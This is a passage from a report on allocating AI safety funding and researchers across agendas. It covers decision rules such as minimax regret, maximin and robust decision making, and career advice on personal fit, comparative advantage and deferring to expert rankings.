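The argument from diminishing returns applies within AI safety as it does between causes, except where an agenda has not reached critical mass. But a funder will need to keep revising its estimate of where returns fall off. In 2016 Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in AI risk over the next decade or so, and that much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving now expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The guess may have been sensible at the time, because the field has since grown and transformative AI looks closer, but it would have been badly wrong as a fixed limit.

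Footholds are valuable too, because a funder cannot quickly hire people who understand an unfamiliar agenda, but their value depends on how much time is left. In the earlier example, the small team gave up 0.25 units and saved 0.6. It would save only 0.4 if AI made further work useless two years after the funder changed its mind, and only 0.2, less than it gave up, if that happened after one year. The argument about track records is weaker in AI safety, since nobody can observe a prevented catastrophe, and success in hen welfare or housing is little evidence of a funder's judgement about AI.

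Values still affect some choices within AI safety. Suppose one grant would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.2 percentage points, and another would reduce the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 0.3. The second is better only if the dictatorship would be more than two-thirds as bad as extinction. People can disagree about that for moral reasons and still use the same scale. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would be half as bad and someone who thinks it would be nine-tenths as bad rank the grants differently, but both consider each grant valuable. The disagreement is deeper with people who, like some attendees of the 2026 summit, do not regard a permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe at all, provided human values survive.

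The welfare of AI systems raises a problem much like that of the hens. Money spent on their welfare does them no good if they have no experiences, but the stakes could be enormous if they can suffer, because companies can run a great many copies at once. Welfare and safety can also conflict, since some safety research involves deceiving or restricting AI systems. A funder could reasonably set aside a small separate budget for welfare and look for projects that both sides would support. For example, a reliable way to check whether an AI's reports about its own internal states are true could help reveal both hidden goals and suffering.

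## Decision rules when probabilities cannot be trusted

A funder can measure outcomes on a common scale and still have no defensible weights for averaging its advisers' conflicting estimates. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing without such weights. Some require dividing effort even when returns are constant, which maximizing expected value never requires.

### One case and three rules

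Suppose that putting the whole field on agenda A would be worth 0.5, where value could be measured as the probability of success. Agenda B is newer, and the planner knows only that putting the whole field on it would be worth between 0.1 and 0.7. If returns are constant and a share s of the field works on B while the rest works on A, the result is worth 0.5(1 − s) + bs, where b is B's true value.

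To maximise **expected value**, the planner needs an average for b. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 0.4 and everyone should work on A. If b is 0.7 with a probability of more than two-thirds and 0.1 otherwise, the average is above 0.5 and everyone should work on B.

The **maximin** rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome here is 0.5 − 0.4s, which falls as more people move to B, so everyone should work on A.

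**Minimax regret**, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, uses the gap between what a choice achieved and what the best choice would have achieved. That gap is the regret, and the planner picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If B turns out to be worth 0.7, the regret is 0.2(1 − s), because everyone should have been on B. If B turns out to be worth 0.1, the regret is 0.4s. The first falls as s rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at s = 1/3. If A is worth a, and B is worth between L and U, the same two lines give

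(U − a)(1 − s) = (a − L)s, so s = (U − a) ÷ (U − L).

| Share on B | Result if B is worth 0.1 | Result if B is worth 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The formula comes from *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009), which Manski wrote with doctors and schools in mind. In the paper's starkest example, everyone in a town has a fatal disease, and one of two treatments cures it, but nobody knows which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the town is certain to save half. Manski thought one could reasonably argue for either.

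Minimax regret leads to a split whenever B might be better or worse than A, even without diminishing returns or a dislike of risk. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, points out that someone who maximises expected welfare will split only if extra success is worth less as success increases. Under minimax regret, that assumption changes the shares but not whether effort is split. For example, if welfare grew with the logarithm of the result, B's share would fall from 33 to 26 percent.

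### Revising the shares as results arrive

Manski's adaptive version of the rule reapplies the same formula whenever new evidence narrows the range. The 2009 paper illustrates it with a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Without the programme, pupils complete 2.7 of the four grades on average. With it, the average could be anything from 0 to 4, so the first share is (4 − 2.7) ÷ 4, or 32.5 percent. A year later, 90 percent of the pupils on the programme have completed their first grade, so the average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9.

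| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of new pupils assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

The adaptive rule gives each year's pupils the division with the smallest possible regret for them, so none of them gives anything up for the sake of later pupils. Bandit rules, by contrast, accept a loss now in order to learn. The adaptive rule produces information only as a by-product, and often more than anyone needs. For example, it might send a third of the field to agenda B when a tenth would be enough to test it properly.

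The rule is also harder to use in research than in a school. The range for the summer programme has to narrow as pupils finish grades, because those results are permanent. Results in AI safety rarely rule out possibilities so clearly. If a year's work showed that B was worth at least 0.3, B's share would rise from a third to a half, but a researcher who doubted the test would keep the old range. Changing the shares is also harder in a research field because it means moving the same people, while a school assigns a new class every year.

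### When maximin ignores the evidence

Even excellent results for B might not persuade someone who follows maximin to choose it. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Review of Economic Studies, 2026), Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye considered a policymaker who sees noisy data before choosing between the status quo and a new policy. The data, such as results from other countries, might not settle the question even in unlimited amounts. They proved that, under a mild condition, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin choice.

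In any situation where the new policy is no better than the status quo, no way of using the data can beat keeping the status quo. So if the status quo's worst outcome occurs in one of those situations, no other plan has a better worst case. This condition always holds when the status quo has a known value, as agenda A does. A planner who committed to maximin before running a noisy trial of B could therefore skip the trial.

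When either option could be arbitrarily bad, every plan usually ties. AI safety is close to that situation, since humanity might go extinct whatever the field works on. Maximin would rank no portfolio above any other if it were applied to final outcomes. It gives an answer in the example only because the planner applies it to chances of success.

Minimax regret has a different problem with noisy data. Montiel Olea and colleagues showed that when the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many plans can tie for the smallest maximum regret, and they may recommend different shares from the same results. They suggest choosing the tied plan that splits least often. In their main example, that plan splits only when the estimated range for the new policy's effect includes both benefit and harm. The one-third share for B is unique because the planner in the earlier example has a range and no noisy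 data.

### How worst-case reasoning can lead to equal shares

Asked how he invested his own pension, Markowitz said, "My intention was to minimize my future regret," and that he had split his contributions evenly between bonds and shares. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, tell this story and give an even split a mathematical defence. Their investor has a first guess about how a set of assets will perform together, but also takes seriously every joint forecast within some distance κ of it. The investor picks the portfolio with the lowest risk in the worst of those forecasts. For many common measures of risk, the worst case is

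risk under the first guess + C × κ × (concentration of the portfolio),

where C is a constant. For one standard measure of distance, the concentration is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 if everything is in one asset and 0.71 if two assets have half each. The larger κ is, the more the last term matters, and equal shares make it as small as possible.

The same arithmetic works for a planner who cares only about the average result. Suppose the first guesses are 0.5 for agenda A and 0.4 for B. The true values may be lower by x and y, and the planner knows only that x² + y² is at most κ².

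| κ | Share on B with the best worst case |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0% |
| 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 41% |

If the values had no lower limit, B's share would approach 50 percent as κ grew.

This is also a worst-case rule, but unlike maximin earlier, it does not put everyone on A, because the planner now assumes that the errors share a limit. If everyone works on A, the worst case puts the whole error on A, but if people work on both agendas, the error has to be divided between them, and each part does less damage. In the earlier case only B was uncertain, so moving people to B could only make the worst case worse. If each agenda could be off by 0.3 regardless of the other, the worst case would be 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B at the same time, and everyone should work on A however large the errors became.

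Maximin can therefore divide effort when the agendas cannot both be at their worst together. In the extreme case of the two advisers from the start of the report, the first put A's prospects at 0.8 and B's at 0.1, and the second put them at 0.2 and 0.3. Averaging their estimates puts everyone on A. Minimax regret puts 12.5 percent on B, because B could be better by only 0.1 while A could be better by 0.7. Maximin puts 75 percent on B, which guarantees 0.275 whichever adviser is right. But if the planner also allows that A's prospects might be 0.2 while B's are only 0.1, maximin puts everyone on A.

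A planner can reasonably treat bad news for one agenda as good news for a rival when the two rely on opposite assumptions, such as which AI architecture will be used. This reasoning does not apply to agendas that would all fail if AI companies ignored their results, so a planner who uses it to justify splitting effort has to explain why the agendas would not fail together.

*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post, applies the result to donors and recommends roughly equal gifts to several charities if the donor is about equally unsure of each. It adds that keeping the money is also an uncertain option, so doubt is a poor reason to give nothing. One reader asked why an even split would be better than choosing a charity at random, and the author thought it was probably because a mixture varies less. The reader suggested that making several options bad at once might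 require a larger total error, which explains the result without assuming risk aversion.

Even splits have done well in investment practice. Pflug and colleagues cite a comparison in which no sophisticated investment method consistently beat an even split, because errors in the estimates outweighed the gains from using them. But they do not recommend even splits in general, and their proof does not cover every way of measuring the distance between forecasts. A later survey, *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (Pflug and Pohl, 2017), notes that investors can often forecast individual assets accurately, in which case treating everything as equally doubtful discards information. This objection is weaker in AI safety, where there is less information to discard.

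An equal split also depends on how someone lists the options, as it did with worldviews. Pflug and colleagues describe experiments in which people choosing pension funds put more money into stocks when the menu contained more stock funds.

### Testing portfolios against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND start from the decision instead of the forecast. Their method, robust decision making, is meant to produce better decisions without better predictions, as Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, puts it. RAND uses it for problems such as water supply and coastal flooding. It has five steps:

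1. The people with a stake in the decision list their goals, their options, the facts they are unsure of, and a model that connects these.
2. Analysts run the model for every option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which each option does badly.
4. They show the decision-makers how the options compare, and how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change the choice.
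5. Everyone looks for an option with fewer weaknesses, often a plan that changes if a warning sign appears, and the process starts again.

In an early study, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 possible futures. Combining the two could do better than a tax alone if buyers had different preferences and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. The combination was preferable when these conditions and serious climate damage were both at least moderately likely, so people could use the result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

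A planner could do the same for research. Suppose one agenda has a ceiling of 0.5 and the other 0.2, but nobody knows which is which. Both follow Kitcher's exponential curve and respond to effort at the same speed, which may be fast (k = 0.05) or slow (k = 0.005). The planner then has four possible futures to consider when allocating 100 researchers. A real study would include many more, with different timelines and critical masses.

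| Future | All on A | 75 on A, 25 on B | 50 on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, quick response | 0.497 | 0.631 | 0.643 |
| A is better, slow response | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| B is better, quick response | 0.199 | 0.552 | 0.643 |
| B is better, slow response | 0.079 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

The even split does worst when agendas respond slowly, whichever agenda is better. A revised plan might therefore start with an even split, measure how much each agenda gains from its first new recruits, and concentrate on the one that looks better if the gains are small but steady.

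*Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) develops a related method for government research on five low-carbon technologies. Three teams had surveyed experts about what more funding would achieve, and their forecasts conflicted. The method keeps the three sets of forecasts separate instead of averaging them, and discards any portfolio that another beats on all three. A government should fund whatever appears in every surviving portfolio and reject whatever appears in none. *Low carbon energy RD portfolios that are robust* (2022) extends the method to disagreement between economic models as well as between experts.

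For example, an AI safety funder might be able to afford two of four projects and have two advisers estimate how much good each project would do.

| Project | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 4 |
| S | 1 | 0 |

P and Q together are worth 9 to the first adviser and 6 to the second, while P and R are worth 6 and 9. Both advisers think each of the remaining pairs is worse than P and Q. The funder should therefore support P and reject S, and the advisers only need to argue about whether to add Q or R.

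The method is attractive because it lets a funder decide part of the budget without resolving the dispute, but it helps less as disagreement widens. In the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, every scenario had a respondent who thought it by far the most likely, so a funder who took all their views seriously would find few projects that were worse than another under every view. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for their problem, in which no way of using the data, however strange, is worse than another in every possible case.

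### Robust satisficing as a vote

Researchers who use these methods often recommend **robust satisficing**, choosing the option that does well enough in the widest range of cases. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether this is a sound rule or only a useful habit. They trace the rule to the worry that a policy that is best under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. Maximin also responds to this worry, but it makes the choice depend entirely on the most pessimistic estimate.

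Mogensen and Thorstad compare the plausible sets of probabilities to members of a committee, each with a vote. If each member votes only for their favourite option, similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60 percent of the committee prefers a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the options include two versions of the combination, each version might get 30 percent, and the tax would win with 40. Under approval voting, members can vote for every option they consider good enough, so both versions keep their support. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, and they consider this a strong reason to prefer it to counting first choices.

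This defence requires a fixed standard for "good enough". RAND researchers have usually defined "good enough" by regret, meaning that an option qualifies if it comes close to the best one available. Adding a new option can then make a previously acceptable one unacceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better, because people would call an uninhabitable Earth a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

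However, the choice of standard can decide which option does best. In the table of four futures, an even split reaches 0.15 in all four, while putting everyone on A reaches it in only three. If the standard is 0.19, putting everyone on A still passes in three futures, but the even split passes in only two. Counting passes also ignores how much each option achieves. When B is better and the response is quick, 0.199 and 0.643 both count as one pass.

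Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a deeper difficulty with counting futures. To say that an option does well in "more" cases, the planner needs a way to measure how many cases there are, and that measure looks much like a probability. They suggest a possible reply, which is that if the evidence supports only a vague opinion, no single set of probabilities is correct, so the weight a planner gives to each set is not the probability that it is correct. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and admit that it does not work when the planner counts futures, since exactly one future will happen.

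### The case for expected value

Someone who prefers expected value can argue that a rough average at least uses everything the planner believes, while the alternative rules discard most of it and rely heavily on a few numbers that are often the least reliable. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote on climate policy, accepts that the evidence does not fix the probabilities but still advises people to "do your best with probabilities and values".

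In Manski's formula, those numbers are the ends of the range. If an enthusiast persuades the planner that B might be worth 0.9, B's share rises from a third to a half, even if the planner thinks 0.9 is extremely unlikely. If the planner maximized expected value instead, a 1 percent chance of 0.9 would hardly matter. Supporters of every agenda would therefore have a reason to present its best case as generously as they could, and grantmakers already struggle with inflated estimates.

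Adding an option that the planner will not choose can also reverse a minimax regret ranking. Suppose a funder must give an indivisible grant to agenda A or agenda B. A's largest regret is 0.2 and B's is 0.4, so the rule selects A. Then agenda C is added to the options. It would be worth nothing in the future where B does badly and 0.95 in the future where B does well.

| Agenda | Value if B does badly | Value if B does well | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
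|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 0.95 | – | 0.50 |

C ranks last, but adding it makes the funder switch from A to B, even though nobody has learned anything new about either. Ranking options by expected value cannot produce this reversal, because an option's expected value does not depend on the other options.

The other main objection is that a funder who sets shares acts as if it had probabilities anyway. With constant returns, someone who maximises expected value would put a third of the field on B only if both agendas seemed equally good. B would then have to be worth 0.5 on average, as it would be with a two-thirds chance of 0.7 and a one-third chance of 0.1. If A were worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the planner knew nothing new about B, the formula would put two-thirds of the field on B. To maximise expected value, that division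 would require the chance of 0.7 to be one-third, so no single opinion about B makes both divisions best. If B is worth 0.4 on average, each division loses 0.033 compared with putting the whole field on the better agenda.

Manski would reply to the last objection that the planner has no such average, and gives up a little to stay close to the best choice whatever happens. With A at 0.5, the split cuts the largest possible regret from 0.2 to 0.13. The reply to the example with C is similar. If the aim is to stay close to the best available result, a new option that could be very valuable is relevant even if the planner does not choose it. RAND's researchers have defended regret by arguing that decision-makers do not want to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more to avoid reversals like the one in the example with C. For a research funder they are probably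 right, because its list of options depends on who happened to apply.

The objection about extremes applies to expected value too, though less strongly. An average of expert opinions depends on which experts the funder asks, and a planner whose average for B moves from 0.49 to 0.51 has to move the entire field to B. By the planner's own estimate, the move makes little difference, but the planner does not trust that estimate. No rival rule escapes all the objections either. Baker and colleagues cite Stoye, who derives minimax regret by dropping some of the assumptions behind expected value and adding others, so choosing between the two rules is partly a matter of choosing which assumption to give up.

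Minimax regret also gives only limited support for dividing people. If a planner rolled a die and sent everyone to B on a one or a two, the average regret in each future would be the same as if a third of the field went there. Anyone who thinks rolling the die is reckless has another reason for splitting, such as wanting to limit regret after the roll as well as before it.

These disputes matter most when returns are close to constant, because maximizing expected value puts everyone on one agenda only in that case. When returns diminish steeply, the rules largely agree. In the table of four futures, if the agendas respond quickly, an even split achieves 0.643 whichever agenda is better, and a planner who knew which was better could achieve only 0.648. If they respond slowly, an even split achieves about 0.04 less than putting everyone on the better agenda, and the planner has to decide how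 far to trust the evidence about which agenda is better.

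## What an individual researcher should work on

Most AI safety researchers choose their own work, so finding the best division of effort doesn't ensure that they will follow it. Suppose all 100 researchers in the original example join A because it has the better prospects. If the agendas respond quickly to effort, the field then has a 0.50 chance of success, compared with 0.65 if 41 of them had gone to B. The researchers are right that A is the better agenda, but each needed to know where one more person would add most.

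Kitcher described this as a mismatch between what is rational for each scientist and what is best for the community. Part of the answer is that someone can think theory A is more likely to succeed and still work on theory B, because A already has enough people. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift, which later evidence vindicated. Kitcher thought geology was better off with this stubborn minority, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

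### Researchers who want a prize

Selfish scientists might divide themselves better than high-minded ones. The scientists in Kitcher's model who each want a prize, for example, share their agenda's chance of winning equally. If both agendas have enough people to be close to their ceilings, each of the n people on A has a chance of about p₁/n, and each person on B has a chance of about p₂/(N − n). People switch until the two chances are equal, which happens when

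n = p₁N ÷ (p₁ + p₂).

If agenda A's prospects are 0.5 and agenda B's are 0.2, about 71 people work on A and 29 on B. This split is proportional to those prospects, even though each person is only trying to win the prize.

The formula is accurate only when an agenda's chance of success rises very quickly with effort. On Kitcher's exponential curve with k = 0.05, B's chance of success is still well below its ceiling with 29 people, and the prize-seekers settle at 79 on A and 21 on B. The field's chance of success is then 0.62, close to the best possible 0.65. With k = 0.005, everyone stays on A, which is also best for the field.

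In the faster case, too many people stay on A because a prize-seeker cares about the average chance of success per person, not how much one more person adds to that chance. At a 79–21 split, another researcher would add about seven times as much to B's chance of success as to A's, but would be about equally likely to win the prize on either.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) used the idea to defend the way science gives credit. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets almost all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens compared this with a scheme called Marge, which rewards researchers according to how much they add to their own project's chance of success. In the example, where only one agenda can work, Marge would produce the best division, 59–41. But if both could work, Marge would also reward people for a success on B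 that was worth little because A had already solved the problem. The priority rule draws more people than Marge does to the project more likely to succeed, which is an advantage when a second success adds little.

For either scheme to work, researchers must know how many people are on each project and how each project responds to effort. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that they know either. Their simulated scientists crowded onto the easier project when they could not see what distant colleagues were doing. In another test, 500 scientists could see everyone but disagreed about how easy the two projects were, though their beliefs were correct on average. Small disagreements put 1 percent on the wrong project. Large ones put 7 percent there, or nearly 12 percent when one project was much easier than the other. Muldoon and Weisberg think the priority rule would make such crowding worse, perhaps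 leaving nobody on the project less likely to succeed.

Kitcher anticipated this objection, arguing that scientists do not need exact probabilities because they often have a rough sense that a method has too many or too few people. The simulation partly supports this, since even large disagreements misplaced few of the 500 scientists. But their errors mostly cancelled out, whereas AI safety researchers who read the same forums may all be wrong in the same direction.

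Credit is also a poor guide when nobody can tell who has succeeded, and AI safety has this problem in an extreme form. Strevens later examined the problem in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). As Viola (2015) summarises the argument in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, many projects have no objective measure of success for years, so colleagues decide whose work looks promising. Researchers then avoid unpopular projects, because colleagues may undervalue the results and funders may withdraw before the projects have had time to prove themselves.

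Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the priority rule also discourages researchers from checking one another's results. A researcher who depends less on credit may therefore do an unusual amount of good by repeating an influential experiment, or by working on an agenda that colleagues dropped because it went out of fashion.

Viola adds that changing methods takes anywhere from a few weeks to many months, so a field loses the least time if it divides its people among agendas when it trains and hires them. Newcomers' choices are therefore especially important to this division, though newcomers usually know the least about the agendas.

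### Personal fit

Personal fit is how productive a person would be on a given agenda. If one agenda is worth half as much as another per unit of work, a researcher who would be three times as productive on it would do 1.5 times as much good there and should choose it. It remains the better choice as long as the researcher would be more than twice as productive on it.

80,000 Hours says in *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of its current career guide, that it would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it. The chapter cites a study of several fields in which the top tenth of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15 percent. The average person in the top tenth therefore contributed about 17 times as much as the average person in the bottom half.

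Some of that gap between people is luck, and a researcher choosing an agenda needs to compare their own output on each option, not their output with other people's. Someone who runs good experiments on language models would probably do similarly good work on control and interpretability. A mathematician might be several times as productive on agent foundations as on either. Fit should therefore count heavily when choosing between kinds of work, but less when choosing between agendas that use the same skills.

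Fit is also hard to predict. The chapter gives correlations between common hiring tests and later performance, taken from a 2022 reanalysis of a century of studies. If test scores and performance both follow bell curves, we can calculate from a correlation how often the higher-scoring of two candidates performs better.

| Test | Correlation with performance | Better-looking candidate is better |
|---|---|---|
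| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Even employers who know a job well are often wrong about who will do it well, and a newcomer's guess about their own fit for an unfamiliar agenda is unlikely to be better. These figures come from people who had already applied for the jobs, so they understate how easily a test could rule out someone wholly unsuited. They are still a good reason to try the work before choosing it and not to give up after one discouraging result.

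### Comparative advantage

The person with a comparative advantage in a role is the one who gives up least elsewhere by taking it. Suppose agendas A and B each need exactly one person. Ana would produce 10 units of work on A or 9 on B, and Ben would produce 6 on A or 2 on B. A unit of work on B is worth 0.8 times as much as a unit on A.

| | Ana on A, Ben on B | Ana on B, Ben on A |
|---|---|---|
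| Value of work on A | 10 | 6 |
| Value of work on B | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Total | 11.6 | 13.2 |

Ana should work on B, even though she is better at A and A is the more valuable agenda. Moving from A to B would reduce the value of her work by 2.8, compared with 4.4 for Ben's.

If A had room for both Ana and Ben and returns were constant, they should both work on A, for a total of 16. With diminishing returns, they should both still work on A if Ben, as the second person there, could achieve more than about 53 percent of his usual output on it. Otherwise Ana should move to B.

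Comparative advantage also matters when agendas are useful only in combination. If the total value were the product of the two agendas' outputs, assigning Ana to B and Ben to A would yield 54, the reverse would yield 20, and assigning both to A would yield nothing.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, from about 2018, adds that other people must respond to one's choice. If Ben will work on B whatever happens, Ana does no good by joining him and should work on A. In an example from the organisation's early days, Benjamin Todd and a colleague were both considering whether to run it or to take a well-paid job and donate to it. Todd ran it because he seemed the better manager and had the lower earning potential.

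*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that cases with two people and two jobs are rare, and that the idea of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps. 80,000 Hours accepts part of this argument and advises people to start with the role in which they would do the most good if nobody coordinated, and to change that choice only if they learn something definite about the other candidates.

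People can also compare themselves with the wrong group. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* points out that someone whose friends are all excellent at starting organisations may conclude that their own advantage is in something else, even if few others in the wider field can start one. In AI safety, the idea of comparative advantage is probably most useful for scarce roles. A good researcher who is also one of the few people able to manage a team may do more good by managing, even if they are a better researcher than anyone they would manage.

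### The advice newcomers get

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* lists several approaches to safety without ranking them. It says that people in the field strongly disagree about what will work, that a researcher should probably be uncertain about their own agenda, and that impact probably depends mainly on fit. It also passes on some tests that employers have suggested:

- For research engineers, Google DeepMind's safety team suggested reproducing a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.
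- A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks.
- The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad mathematical knowledge and a lot of thought about alignment.

Some of these tests date from 2023 or earlier. Now that AI assistants do much of the coding, finishing a program is weaker evidence of ability than it used to be. A newcomer could instead test whether they can find the mistakes in an experiment an AI wrote.

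In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (updated September 2025), Nanda advises newcomers to spend a month or less on the basics and then do projects lasting one to five days. Nanda also tells them to avoid fads and to approach mentors who will have time for them, who are usually not the most famous ones. Short projects are a quick way for newcomers to find out whether they enjoy interpretability and are good at it, but not whether they would be better at something else. One recent graduate who had read the guide asked how long to spend choosing between agendas before learning the basics of any. Since projects can be this short, a newcomer could reasonably try two or three agendas before committing to one.

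The right choice also depends on career stage and on how soon powerful AI arrives. The notes to Todd's interview on Wiblin's podcast, recorded in May 2026, make this point by contrasting a new graduate with a senior government official, who could have far more influence straight away. Suppose a newcomer could do useful experiments after six months of preparation, or be twice as productive at theory after three years. Theory is the better choice only if research will still be useful more than five and a half years from now.

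### Whether to follow a ranking

A newcomer could skip much of this comparison and join whichever agenda experienced people rank highest, because newcomers have seen too few projects succeed or fail to judge well what is feasible. Supervision is also easier to find on some agendas than others. Several training programmes offer places in interpretability, for example. A beginner who is twice as productive with a good mentor has reason to accept a somewhat less valuable agenda. Enthusiasm can also bias the choice. Someone who loves mathematics may overrate the arguments for a mathematical agenda.

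However, experienced researchers are more reliable on some questions than others. The career guide says intuition is trustworthy only with quick feedback, frequent practice and a stable environment. Senior researchers get that kind of feedback on whether an experiment is likely to work, but nobody gets it on whether an agenda will prevent a catastrophe, so it makes sense to defer to them more about whether a project is feasible than about which threat model is right.

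Convenience probably already influences what researchers choose to work on. The good tutorials and cheap experiments that helped interpretability grow would attract people whether or not the field needed more researchers. An expert's ranking of research areas might correct this, but it might also send everyone to a different area at once.

Copying an expert can harm the field even when the expert judges better than those who copy. Suppose 100 newcomers must choose between two agendas with ceilings of 0.5 and 0.2, without knowing which is which. Each newcomer judging alone has a 60 percent chance of picking the better agenda, and an expert has a 75 percent chance.

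| | Quick response (k = 0.05) | Slow response (k = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Each newcomer judges alone | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| All follow the expert | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Newcomers who judge alone do better in the quick case because they spread out, not because they judge well. If they had all chosen by coin toss, the chance of success would still have been about 0.64. The expert's opinion is useful, but when the expert gives only a ranking, everyone joins the top agenda. If the expert had recommended 60 people for one agenda and 40 for the other, following that advice would also have given a chance of about 0.64. A newcomer should therefore ask whether a ranking compares the agendas as a whole or the good that one more person would do on each.

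Rankings also go out of date, and readers turn them into rules even though no single list can suit every reader. 80,000 Hours once heavily emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and later tried to correct the impression this had left. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, some readers then concluded that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone, though the organisation still thought it best for a substantial number of people.

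Another weakness is that a ranking includes only the agendas that already exist. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that new theories have to come from the same people who could be developing old ones. In its model, the next contribution to a theory is worth

(A + 1)^α ÷ (P + 1),

where A is the number of people now working on the theory, P is the number of contributions so far, and α measures how much people gain from working on the same thing. A contribution that starts a new theory is worth 1. If α is 1.5, joining 99 others is worth more than starting something new until they have made 999 contributions. This formula is an assumption, and a beginner is rarely the best person to found an agenda. But an experienced researcher on a crowded agenda should at least consider it.

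### Making the choice

Newcomers should write down their own ranking of a few agendas, with reasons, before asking what others think. Once they have heard a respected researcher's opinion, they will find it hard to tell how much of their view is their own. The ranking can be very rough. Its main use at this stage is to show which uncertainties matter, such as whether someone would be any good at theory.

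They can then estimate their fit, starting with the quickest tests. 80,000 Hours suggests a few hours of reading, then about 20 hours of more reading and conversations with people who do the work, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then considering an internship or a degree. It suggests stopping when further tests no longer change the ranking. To compare two agendas fairly, a newcomer could spend the same time on a small project in each and ask someone who does not know their preference to assess both.

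The next step is to find out who would otherwise fill each role. 80,000 Hours recommends asking hiring managers how good the other candidates are and what those candidates would do if rejected. Suppose a newcomer has offers to work on agendas A, B and C. If the newcomer declined, another candidate would fill the role on A or B, but the role on C would stay empty.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
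| Value of a unit of work | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Newcomer's output | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Value of newcomer's work | 4 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Value of other candidate's work in the role | 3 | 4 | – |
| Value of other candidate's work elsewhere | 1 | 2 | – |
| What the newcomer adds by accepting | 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The newcomer adds most by joining C, even though A is the most valuable agenda and the newcomer's own work would be worth most on B. The advantage over B is small and would disappear if work on C were worth a fifth less than estimated. Roles like C are probably more common at senior levels, where organisations struggle to find anyone suitable. A training programme that turns away most applicants can usually replace one good beginner with another.

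The newcomer should only then adjust their ranking to other people's, and should ask where those people got their opinions. Suppose ten colleagues prefer A, and eight of them got that view from the same essay. The newcomer has heard three independent opinions, one from the essay and two from the other colleagues. If each independent judge is right 60 percent of the time and the newcomer starts out undecided, three who prefer A make it about 77 percent likely that A is better. Ten independent judges who prefer A would make it 98 percent likely.
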